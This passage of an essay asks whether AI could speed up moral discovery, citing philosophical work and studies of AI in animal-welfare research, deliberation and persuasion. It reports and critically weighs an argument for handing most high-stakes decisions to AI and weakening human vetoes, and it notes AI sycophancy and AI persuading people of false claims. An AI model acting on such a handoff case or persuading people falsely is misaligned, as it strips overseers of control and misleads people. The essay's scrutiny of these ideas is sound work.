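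The 1,000 years could be too long, because practices often die out for reasons unrelated to morality, and lock-in that fixed people's beliefs but not their technology might not preserve a particular practice for centuries. It could also be too short, because a society that spread beyond Earth could last far longer. Such a society could also have far more victims each year.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that settling other star systems could lock in moral errors, because the first settlers might claim nearly all the resources anyone will ever be able to reach. If the law let them keep whatever they reached first, a few people could control almost everything. Dividing the resources equally among everyone alive at the time might give shares to people who would waste them, and some environmentalists would object to any settlement at all.

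Moorhouse and MacAskill also discuss digital beings, which might one day greatly outnumber humans. If the law treated them as property, their owners could keep them in far worse conditions than necessary. If they had full rights, including the vote, and their numbers grew faster than the human population, they would soon hold most of the votes. If that turned out to be a mistake, humans could no longer reverse it by voting.

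## What superintelligence could add to moral inquiry

The claim that forgoing superintelligence slows moral discovery assumes that a superintelligence would recognise wrongs that people would otherwise recognise later or never. It might do so because it reasoned better than people, thought more and faster, had less to gain from the practices it judged, or knew more facts. These advantages would help with different kinds of error, but only if the system sought moral truth, which intelligence alone may not guarantee.

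### Better reasoning

Nick Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that human brains are poorly suited to philosophy. In a passage that Forethought quotes, he compares the most celebrated philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs", barely able to do philosophy at all. On this view, ethics has advanced slowly because its problems are too hard for us, and training more philosophers would not help much.

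Better reasoning would be most useful where able people have thought hard about a question and still disagree. One such question is how to compare populations of different sizes. Totalism simply adds up everyone's welfare. A critical-level theory first subtracts a fixed amount for each person, so an extra happy person makes the world better only if their welfare is above that level. Suppose the critical level is 5:

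| World | Value on totalism | Value on the critical-level theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion people with a welfare of 100 each | 100 billion | 95 billion |
| 10 trillion people with a welfare of 1 each | 10 trillion | −40 trillion |

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that a civilisation could lose almost all the value open to it through a single philosophical mistake. The essay supports this by comparing two worlds under two moral theories. Totalism values the first world at 1% of the second, while the critical-level theory ranks the second far below a world with no people at all. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought.

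A better reasoner might find an argument that settles the question, if there is one. But in the follow-up essay *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog concedes that careful reasoning may only make a thinker's beliefs consistent. Someone who starts from false intuitions could end up with consistent but false beliefs. Both population theories are already consistent, and people choose between them largely by which has the less repellent implications.

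People did not need superhuman reasoning to find the moral errors they have corrected so far. The Germantown settlers only had to ask their readers whether they would want to be slaves. But people can only have corrected errors that human reasoning can find, so we can't tell from history how many other errors there are.

### More reflection, and faster

More thinking would help with wrongs that people have overlooked, as opposed to wrongs they have examined and misjudged. Bentham's Bulldog gives the suffering of wild animals as an example. He says that almost all sentient beings are wild animals, and that most people ignore their suffering because they have never thought about it. An AI could examine every accepted practice in every industry, including thousands that no ethicist has studied. If the disjunctive argument is right, this search could be valuable.

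The search could also be fast, because philosophy needs few experiments and AI philosophers would rarely have to wait for results. Forethought imagines that each person could run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each covering millions of years. Speed would matter most for new practices that grow as quickly as factory farming did. But more thinking doesn't help with every question. Stefan Torges points out in Forethought's *How long is the long reflection?* that there may be little further evidence to find on some questions, such as whether we live in a simulation.

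Faster thinking shortens only part of the delay in recognising a wrong. Suppose a society takes 10 years to work out the argument against a wrong and another 40 to persuade people. An AI that worked out the argument instantly would save at most 10 of those 50 years. The argument against slavery was available for all 99 years between the Germantown protest of 1688 and the London campaign of 1787.

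### Less self-interest and bias

People are poor judges of practices they profit from, as Anderson argues about slaveholders. A superintelligence would not own plantations or eat meat, so it might more clearly recognize wrongs that people find lucrative or pleasant. Bentham's Bulldog goes further and thinks an AI could in principle have any virtue to an arbitrarily high degree. Evolution shaped humans without regard to morality, whereas developers can train an AI to be honest and compassionate.

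Some biases have nothing to do with self-interest. One is scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel about as strongly about a thousand deaths as about a million. Philosophical Multicore, a newsletter, suggests it should be possible to prove that an intuition about enormous populations of happy people results from this bias and conflicts with people's other values. A superintelligence might find many such proofs, and people could check them without having to trust it.

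However, an AI can acquire biases in training. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, notes that today's language models learn from human ratings to satisfy users and avoid offending them, even to the point of sycophancy. A model trained on the books of 1750 and the ratings of Jamaican planters would have no financial stake in sugar, but the planters would have rated it poorly for calling slavery wrong. In a Forethought podcast, Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discuss a similar danger, that rejecting AI's moral conclusions because they sound weird could lock in something mediocre. A superintelligence might also have a stake of its own in at least one moral question, what people owe to AIs.

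### Better factual knowledge

Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, Forethought) says that much apparent moral disagreement may be factual in this way, or may rest on mistakes in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. A superintelligence could clear up many of these disagreements. Finding out whether shrimps feel pain, for example, would change the verdict on shrimp farming for everyone who already thinks that pain matters.

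Factual claims are the easiest for people to check, because other scientists can repeat an experiment. People also need superintelligence least for these claims, because human researchers can look for the same facts with more limited tools. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros expect such tools to speed up philosophy as well.

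Consciousness is an awkward case because it is partly a factual question and partly a philosophical one. An experiment can show that a shrimp tends its wounds, but it can't show which theory of consciousness is correct. Bentham's Bulldog considers the possibility that a system must itself be conscious to learn certain facts about consciousness. If so, he would want people to build conscious AIs to do the moral reflection. People might then wrong those AIs before the reflection had produced an answer.

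### The case for handoff

Someone who expects all four advantages could still want people to make the final decisions, but Bentham's Bulldog favours an eventual handoff, in which AI systems would make most high-stakes decisions themselves. He favours this because he expects them to become more virtuous and more intelligent than people and to decide faster. He says they should also be morally reflective, meaning that they change their values in response to good arguments. He regards an AI that locked in present human values as a serious danger, and asks the reader to imagine any past society locking in its own.

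He compares three possible futures. In the best, AIs discover the true moral theory and follow it. In the second, if there are no moral truths, AIs could seek a compromise among the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half of humanity would end up as totalists and a fifth as critical-level theorists, those views would get 50% and 20% of the seats in an imagined parliament. In the third, which he expects if people stay in charge, no moral theory guides what people do. He guesses that the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that the unguided future would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise, and so less than 1% of the value of the best. These guesses depend on his view that most of the possible value lies in filling space with flourishing minds.

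Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most critical decisions only when AIs met six conditions:

- Alignment: there is strong evidence that they have no hidden aims, either from good behaviour when they had a chance to misbehave or from research into their internal workings.
- Philosophical aptitude: they want to find moral truths, sometimes hold views that people don't, and respond to new evidence. Professional philosophers could judge whether they surpass the best humans.
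- No lock-in: they remain willing to revise their values, and do not try to fix the ones they happen to have.
- Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which he says is not true of current AIs.
- Intelligence: they are able enough for the decisions in question, and immensely superior to people before they take over most of them.
- Testing: they have made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company, and people have spent a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with them.

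These conditions are demanding, and he does not claim that anyone is sure to meet them. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that it is possible to build an AI that answers the important moral questions correctly. He also thinks that something like today's models with better judgement would improve on human decision-makers, even if it could not resolve the hardest questions.

The essay is more about whether to hand off than about when. Bentham's Bulldog is content to wait until people are sure they have solved alignment, unless the alternative is worse. His argument is therefore compatible with a long delay and is strongest against a permanent ban. But he warns that short-term measures against handoff could make it less likely ever to happen.

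### Why he wants more than advice

Many people would prefer a hybrid system in which humans consult a superintelligence but keep the decisions. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this as a temporary stage. In chess, he notes, a human working with a program could for a time beat a stronger program. But he expects the hybrid stage to end, and gives three reasons why handoff would then be better.

Once AIs make better decisions than people, he argues, they will usually be right when the two disagree. He compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. But a chess blunder loses one game, while some political decisions can't be undone. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of its disagreements with people. A human veto would still do less harm overall if a wrong decision by the AI did more than 19 times as much harm as blocking a right one. That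 could be true of a few irreversible decisions but is unlikely for routine ones. We also know Carlsen is better than a beginner because he wins, and ethics has no comparable test.

His second reason is that people would ignore the advice that matters most. If a superintelligence told people that wild animal suffering was extremely important, most of them probably wouldn't care much. He points out that people who decide that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give most of their money to charity, rarely change their behaviour. Easy reforms tend to happen first, so the remaining ones will be those that people resist most. He thinks past societies with AI advisers would have avoided some of their worst errors but kept many others.

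The experiments on meat partly support him. The ethics class in California changed opinions more than purchases, but it did change some purchases, and opinions may affect votes. Wild animals are a harder case than farmed ones because helping them might require large and risky interventions in nature. Someone could agree that their suffering matters and still reasonably hesitate to intervene.

The third reason is speed. Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to bring decisions that people cannot make quickly enough, and doubts that human judgement will improve in time. This reason is strongest in emergencies. A society can usually take a few years to consider whether a long-standing practice is wrong, although if it is, the practice will continue to harm its victims during those years.

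Handoff would bring pass-through close to 1, since an AI that recognised a wrong could end it without first persuading anyone. But two of the safeguards Bentham's Bulldog proposes would undo some of this gain. He thinks an early handoff should be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. People who disliked a policy on wild animals could then take back control, so the AIs would again depend on their consent. He also suggests that humans could keep the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. He admits in a footnote that serious moral errors could continue in the human part. Every wrong under way today is in that part, so this compromise would not help the victims.

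### Why advice might be ignored

Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that superintelligent advice would be enough, although they expect AI to become better at ethical reasoning than any human. Their doubts are about the people receiving the advice.

People may not want open-ended moral reflection. A religious believer or an environmentalist might ask an AI how to serve their cause, but not whether to give it up. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe someone buying their partner a birthday present. This person may suspect that after countless years of reflection they would see no reason to put their partner's interests above a stranger's, but they would probably still buy the present.

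People may also hear the conclusion and not be persuaded in an afternoon by an argument that would persuade them after a million years of reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. In the subtitle of his essay for Forethought, Torges says that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". An AI could tell people what they would value after thousands of years of reflection, but they would not have lived through the changes that would lead them to value it. Torges expects these future selves to seem extremely alien and to want worlds that we don't understand or care about, so he does not think it obvious that we should defer to them.

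Wealth might make moral advice easier to follow. If AI makes people millions of times richer, they could satisfy their own wants and still have almost everything left for others. Moorhouse and MacAskill find little sign so far that wealth has this effect. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

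Finally, people who reflect sincerely might reach different conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles. People today may agree on the value of health and wealth only because nobody has reflected very far and both are useful for almost any purpose. With more advanced technology, someone who values only pleasure might aim for permanent bliss, while someone who values satisfied preferences might find that life close to worthless.

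If there are moral truths, as moral realism holds, people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think the truth would probably seem alien to most people, who might then believe it without acting on it, or avoid learning it in case it moved them to act against their interests. If there are no moral truths, what people ought to do will be closer to what they already want, but there is less reason to expect them to agree.

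Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether humanity will achieve most of the value the future could have, which they think would require agreement about exactly which experiences and societies are best. Ending a moral catastrophe requires much less agreement. Quakers, evangelicals and followers of Bentham could all oppose slavery without agreeing on a theory of welfare. Their point about divergence is therefore a weaker reason to doubt moral discovery than to doubt that humanity will reach an ideal future. Their points about indifference and the choice of advisers apply to both.

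### Checking a moral claim

Suppose a superintelligence announces that some ordinary practice is a moral catastrophe, for reasons nobody can follow. People would have to distinguish a true claim that seems alien from a false one that is argued persuasively. They will miss the discoveries they most need if they trust only conclusions they already find plausible, but trusting whatever convinces them may lead them to commit a new wrong while trying to end a supposed one.

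An adviser's success in persuading people is weaker evidence for a claim if the adviser is also good at making false claims convincing. Suppose a strange moral claim has a 5% chance of being true, and people would find the case for it convincing 95% of the time if it were true. If a human advocate could make a false claim convincing 10% of the time, then finding the case convincing should raise the probability to 33%. If a superintelligence could do so 90% of the time, the probability should rise only to 5.3%. People would need some other reason to trust the superintelligence, such as evidence that it was trying to find the truth.

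Ethics has no clear test of success comparable to winning a game of Go. Lu describes how professional Go players began to study and adopt strange-looking moves they first saw from AlphaGo, a program that had beaten top human players. In another Forethought essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt says that conceptual research is hard to automate because there is no verifiable signal of progress.

Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways around this. One is to have each generation of AIs train a slightly better one. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce, so human philosophers could train AIs slightly better than themselves by grading the quality of the AIs' reasoning, not whether they agree with it. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. Moorhouse doubts in the Forethought podcast that this would work well enough. Small errors could build up. If each of ten steps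 independently has a 95% chance of preserving good judgement, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten do. The process could also produce highly skilled Kantians and utilitarians who still disagree.

In the other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train many superintelligences with different rules for forming beliefs, such as how much weight to give intuitions or simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the best performers about ethics. This is better than trusting the most eloquent system, but a system may not need true moral intuitions to forecast well. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that either plan could fail, and suggests using several methods and trusting them where they agree. Their agreement would be stronger evidence the more independent they are, because ten systems that learned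 from the same books could share the same mistakes.

History might provide another test. Cotton-Barratt suggests working out how to get a model trained only on old data to rederive modern theoretical work. In ethics, researchers could train a model only on texts from before 1600 and see whether it came to condemn slavery. If it did, that would be impressive, but it would show only that the model's reasoning leads to our values, which may also be mistaken.

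Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, thinks the difficulty is more fundamental. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he asks what philosophy is and how people solve its problems. They seem to make progress without understanding how, so developers can't simply write the method into an AI. They could train an AI to imitate philosophers, but it would be hard to tell whether it had learned to find the truth or only to sound like someone who does. In an earlier post, Dai warned that even well-meaning AI could corrupt human values by exposing people to arguments and situations that their judgement can't handle. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, adds that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them. People would have to assess how the AIs approach such questions, because they couldn't check the answers themselves.

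### Deferring to moral testimony

People accept most of what they know about medicine and physics on the word of others. Many philosophers think accepting a moral verdict this way is more troubling. Alison Hills (2009) gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but knows that it raises moral questions. She asks a reliable friend instead of thinking about them herself, and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but says she doesn't understand why. Eleanor could not explain the verdict or apply it to a new case, and if she gives up meat, she is not doing so for the reasons that make eating it wrong.

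David Enoch (2014) replies that refusing to defer can put other people at risk. He describes a man who believes each of his country's wars is just when it begins and later realises that it wasn't, while a friend usually judges correctly from the start. Enoch thinks that when the next war begins, the man should trust his friend's judgement over his own. If he relied on his own judgement, he would be more likely to support an unjust war, and other people would bear the risk for the sake of his moral independence.

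If the choice is between ending a wrong sooner and understanding it better, Enoch's argument is stronger, because waiting harms the victims. But the man in his example has a reason to trust his friend, having come to see for himself that the friend was right about earlier wars. Sarah McGrath (2011) points out that moral experts are generally hard to identify, because we have no independent way to check their answers, as we can check a weather forecaster's. An AI could build a record only on moral questions that people eventually came to understand, and success on those would be weaker evidence about claims people could never understand.

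Apart from Hills's objection, understanding also has a practical use. A society that knows why a practice is wrong can notice when the same reason applies to another practice, or when a reform goes too far. If it has only a list of verdicts, it must ask the AI about each new case, and it will have trouble noticing if the AI starts giving wrong verdicts.

*AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses building AI that aims directly at the good instead of at what humans want. It describes this approach as plausible but risky, because nobody knows how to be confident that moral reflection would keep working as a system grew to superintelligence. It favors first using AI to help many people think and cooperate better. Those people might later choose to hand over to AI, but they would already be reflecting well when they decided, so less would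 depend on the AI getting everything right.

Until people have a better way to check moral claims, how far they defer to an AI should depend on what happens if it is wrong. If an AI with a good scientific record says that shrimps suffer as they suffocate, a farm can stun them first and lose little if the claim is false. If the same AI says that people should eliminate every predator on Earth to protect prey, and they do, they may be unable to bring the predators back if the claim is false.

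## What people working with AI tools can find

People can already use AI for much of the work of moral discovery while setting the tasks and checking the results themselves. AI can help them establish facts, find inconsistencies in their moral judgements, come up with arguments, identify overlooked victims, deliberate in large groups, and spread their findings. It helps with some of these tasks much more than with others.

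Farmed crickets are a good test case because they are numerous and few people have thought about their welfare. *Chains of Commerce*, a review of animal welfare in the wildlife trade, cites an estimate that the trade sold or killed 370 to 430 billion crickets in 2020. The earlier calculation of the cost of delay did not include them.

### Establishing the facts

If crickets feel nothing, farming them probably does them no wrong. Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*, an article by the scientists involved, describes an experiment on 80 house crickets. In random order, the scientists touched one antenna of each cricket with a probe heated to 65°C, touched it with an unheated probe, and left the cricket alone, filming it for ten minutes each time. Observers scored the films without knowing which treatment they were watching.

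*Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, a preprint, reports that touching a cricket's antenna with a hot probe more than doubled the chance that the cricket would groom that antenna. The crickets also spent about four times as long grooming it as they did in the other conditions. They concentrated on the heated side and kept grooming for minutes, so a simple reflex is unlikely to explain the behavior. Neither the cricket's sex nor a more stressful environment made any difference. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (2024) reports a similar effect in bees over the first two minutes.

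An animal might still tend a wound without feeling anything. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, a review of research on crustaceans, concludes that each study of this kind makes it more likely that they feel pain, but that no one will probably ever know for certain. The evidence is also mixed. For example, morphine does not seem to work as a painkiller in crustaceans.

AI could make such experiments larger. The cricket study produced 240 films, or 40 hours of video, and people scored them by eye. *A Machine Learning Framework Integrating DeepLabCut and SimBA for Quantifying Aggressive Behavior* describes a system that scores the behaviour of swimming crabs automatically. Researchers first label examples of each behaviour in video clips. One program then tracks the crab's body from frame to frame, and another classifies its behaviour from those movements. A similar system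 could score a thousand crickets almost as easily as 80, which would help scientists detect smaller effects. But it would recognise only the behaviours people had labelled, so it could miss a sign of pain that nobody had thought to include.

Faster scoring would shorten only part of the research. *Effects of analgesia on the response to a noxious stimulus* (Kasiouras, Rotllant and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lidocaine and aspirin change how Norway lobsters react to electric shocks. The 105 lobsters arrived in August 2022 and needed about four weeks to settle before the experiments, which ran until early October. AI might have shortened the three and a half years between the experiments and publication in April 2026, but not the time the lobsters needed to settle.

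AI can also analyse the sounds animals make. Lefèvre, Sypherd and Briefer (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms can predict emotional valence across ungulate vocalizations*, trained a program to sort the calls of seven species of hoofed mammals by whether they expressed pleasant or unpleasant emotions. It was right 89% of the time, or 84% when both kinds of call are given equal weight. Farms could use such a program to monitor barns day and night. However, researchers had to decide beforehand which situations the animals found pleasant, and the program can't correct that judgement when it applies it to new recordings.

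This is a bigger problem for animals whose lives people understand less well. *Dolph2Vec* (2026) presents a model trained on recordings of roughly 180,000 dolphin whistles. The model found patterns that may be units smaller than a whistle, but its developers note that it does not account for the dolphins' behaviour and surroundings, which people would need to know to interpret the whistles. *The Double Contingency Problem* (2025) makes a similar criticism of AI research on animal communication in general. Programs have become much better at identifying which species is calling, and *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (2025) reports a threefold improvement for species absent from its model's training data. However, identifying a species does not show what it is communicating.

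AI can also summarise what scientists already know. Welfare Footprint, a research group, estimates how long animals spend in pain and how intense the pain is. The group's *Can AI power the Global Mapping and Quantification of Animal Suffering?* (2024) describes an AI tool that drafts these estimates for people to revise. For the surgical castration of piglets, the drafts fell within the researchers' own margins of uncertainty at every level of pain except "annoying". This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, and the model's training data may have included the researchers' published work. A forum post about the same project, with the same title and updated in April 2026, describes plans for an atlas that would compare suffering across species, products and farming systems.

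An AI tool that relies on existing research will have the same gaps as that research. *Methods for quantifying and prioritizing shrimp welfare threats* (McKay and McAuliffe, 2024) estimates the pain that 18 threats cause farmed shrimp, but leaves out hatcheries because scientists have studied them less. An AI could produce a number for hatcheries anyway, and a reader might not realise how little evidence there was for it.

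Many hidden facts concern people rather than animals. In 2021 Gavin McDonald and colleagues used satellite tracking to look for forced labour at sea. They trained a program on the movements of fishing vessels already under suspicion, then applied it to about 16,000 vessels. It classed 14% to 26% of them as high risk. That rating is a reason to inspect a vessel, but an inspector would still have to board it to find out whether the crew were free to leave. Where the evidence is in private records, *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* suggests that a highly trustworthy AI could act as a witness. The AI might read a company's files and report only whether the company was breaking a labour standard. Companies and campaigners would both have to trust it, and the post does not explain how to build such an AI.

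### Finding inconsistencies

People can give an AI their principles and their verdicts on particular cases and ask which of them conflict. Doing this without AI would take a long time, because 1,000 verdicts make 499,500 pairs to compare.

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) offers an explanation for why people miss such conflicts. It describes moral reasoning as having breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of beings or groups a person considers separately, plus the number of ways these affect one another. Depth is how far ahead the person traces the consequences. Considering 10 groups that all affect one another gives a breadth of 100 (10 groups and 90 effects), while 20 groups give 400. People with limited time therefore lump groups together or stop thinking about consequences early. Someone who lumps all insects together as "bugs" will treat crickets like the rest,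 whatever the evidence about them. The paper does not test its mathematical theory on people, but the theory suggests that extra computing power could help people consider more groups without reasoning less carefully about each.

An AI might point out that British law recognises crabs and lobsters, but not insects, as sentient. Scientists looking for evidence of sentience in crabs and lobsters check, among other things, whether they protect an injury, and crickets do this too. A legislator could respond by extending the law to crickets, finding a relevant difference between the two groups, or becoming less confident about crabs. Pointing out the inconsistency doesn't settle which response is right. The same method could have shown a slave-owner that his views on liberty conflicted with owning slaves, but he might have resolved the conflict by giving up his belief in liberty.

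AI tools can be inconsistent themselves. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas however the question was worded. Such a model could advise against both stunning crickets before slaughter and slaughtering them without stunning. People can catch this fault by asking the question both ways, though other faults may be harder to anticipate.

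### Arguments, objections and overlooked victims

Philosophers proposed using AI to help with moral reasoning before the technology existed. In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu described an "artificial moral advisor". Users would tell it their moral principles, and it would gather relevant facts and recommend what to do based on those principles. It would be more consistent than its users and less swayed by emotion. In 2020 Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected to designs in which the machine does most of the reasoning. They proposed a Socratic assistant that would question users about their evidence, concepts and logic but leave them to reach their own conclusions.

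An AI adviser that starts from a user's principles can help someone who cares about all suffering discover that they should care about crickets. If the user's principles exclude insects, the adviser would only help them apply that exclusion more consistently. A Socratic assistant could ask why they exclude insects, though they might already have an answer.

Today's chatbots can play either role. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), by Danica Dillion and colleagues, compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, the newspaper column that Appiah writes. On average, the 900 Americans who rated both found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This shows that a model can write moral advice that ordinary readers respect, but not that the advice was right. Also, most of the dilemmas people send to a newspaper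 concern their own lives, not practices that a whole society has overlooked.

An AI can also list possible victims for people to investigate. If asked who food production might harm, it could suggest larvae in shrimp hatcheries or the insects that pesticides kill, whose number Down To Earth puts in the trillions. But models learn from what people have written, so they tend to absorb people's attitudes. Jotautaitė and colleagues tested this in *Speciesism in AI* (2025), using about 1,000 statements that favour one species over another. The models usually recognised the favouritism but rarely condemned it. In longer texts, they often justified harming farmed animals but refused to justify harming other animals. This reflects common attitudes, as one would expect, but a search for overlooked victims needs to avoid this kind of error. People can ask a model to set common opinion aside, but it's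 hard to know how well it has done so.

Long lists also take time to check. Suppose an AI lists 1,000 suspect practices, 10 of which are real moral catastrophes. If reviewers correctly flag 90% of the real ones and wrongly flag 10% of the others, they will flag 108 practices, including 9 real catastrophes. About 92% of the flagged practices would be false alarms, and investigating each one might require experiments like the one on crickets. Because AI can generate suggestions quickly, investigating them may now be the slower part of the search.

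### Deliberating in large groups

Public deliberation on a moral question can take decades. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the 20-year process by which the United States changed its rules for allocating donor kidneys, after objections that the old rules might be unfair to groups such as the elderly. Patients, doctors and others gave their views over many rounds of consultation, and the new rules won wide praise.

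Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help groups find common ground more quickly. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model uses the opinions to draft perhaps 32 statements that the group might agree on. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chooses a winner by treating the predicted rankings as ballots. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

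*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants, who slightly preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* puts the figure at 56%, where 50% would mean no preference. Groups that used the AI became less divided, while groups that talked without a mediator did not. The AI took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes. According to Tessler and colleagues, the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight.

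A group can agree and still be wrong. If Jamaican planters had used the machine in 1750, they might have agreed on better food for slaves without questioning slavery. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) discusses Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. The machine also counts only its participants' preferences. An earlier version could be set to consider only the most dissatisfied participant, but even that setting would not help crickets unless a participant spoke up for them.

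Another approach is to prepare people for a discussion instead of mediating it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot much like the assistant that Lara and Deckers imagined. It asks people what they think, know and assume, and how an opponent might reason, without telling them what to conclude. The 1,173 American participants, in 391 groups of three, discussed policies such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with the chatbot, some answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

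The researchers scored each discussion for qualities such as the reasons people gave and their respect for counterarguments. The chatbot groups scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the writing groups and 0.31 higher than the video groups, so the average chatbot group had a better discussion than roughly 62% of the video groups. The benefit was largest in groups whose members disagreed. People who used the chatbot also reported more empathy for opponents. They tended to change their opinions before the discussion began, whereas the others changed theirs during it. One weakness is that the same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, although the researchers checked a sample of 108 messages by hand.

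AI facilitation does not always help. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to divide money between charities. Participants' satisfaction averaged 4.5 with or without an AI facilitator, though ratings this high left little room for improvement.

Talking to an AI alone can resemble deliberation in some ways. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and with experts, then answers the questions again. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls with one of six language models. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said their views had changed. On average, their opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, while the opinions of people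 who talked to the models about travel did not. Unlike the polls, however, the AI conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

These methods still require people to read, write and concentrate. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the main limit on large-scale deliberation and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Millions of people could then take part with little effort. But if a representative told its owner that the group had decided to protect crickets, that would not give the owner a reason to care about crickets, and the owner might vote against the policy.

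### Spreading a finding

The Germantown settlers made a sound argument against slavery but had few means of spreading it. Someone with a sound argument today could have an AI discuss it with many people at once.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive AI systems and people are in text conversations. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations with one or the other. In the first experiment, the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

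The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply on average and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. These limits cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

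Talking with AI also changed how much people gave to charity. In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with AI gave 21.3 pence more. This is encouraging for moral discovery, because people often accept a moral argument without acting on it. But when the researchers offered people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect. AI's effect on opinions also fell, from 12.9 points to 1.9, among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months.

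AI persuades people of false claims as well. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that people could hardly tell when the AI was making things up. A campaigner could use AI to tell people about the experiment on crickets, but a cricket farm could also use it to tell them that insects cannot feel pain. Their efforts may largely cancel out if both sides have equally good AI, but if only one can afford it, that side gains an advantage whether or not it is right.

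*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which reading a general warning beforehand helped participants resist an AI that tried to change their minds. However, a general warning might make people equally resistant to a true claim about crickets. For moral discovery, it would be better to help people distinguish true claims from false ones, perhaps by having a second AI check the first one's facts during the conversation.

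### Why mathematics is easier to check

AI systems produced many mathematical results in 2026, and people could often check them by formal proof. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a simple program confirms that each step follows from the previous ones. People don't have to trust the system that found the proof or understand how it found it. They still need to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant, but this is usually much easier than finding the proof.

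A program could check some moral arguments in the same way:

1. Crickets can feel pain.
2. It is wrong to cause pain to animals without a good reason.
3. Cricket farms cause pain without a good reason.
4. Therefore, what cricket farms do is wrong.

A proof checker could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true. Mathematicians mostly agree on which axioms to start from, but people who dislike the conclusion of a moral argument can reject one of its premises. Experiments can provide evidence about the first premise, and farm inspections can provide evidence about part of the third. The second premise is a matter of moral judgement, and so is what counts as a good reason.

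People can safely delegate more to AI when they can check its results. They can have an AI work on a mathematical problem and keep whatever a proof checker accepts. In moral inquiry, they can check factual claims by repeating experiments, though this is slower and less conclusive. For moral premises they have to rely on their own judgement, so it matters whether using AI tools impairs it.

### How AI tools can mislead their users

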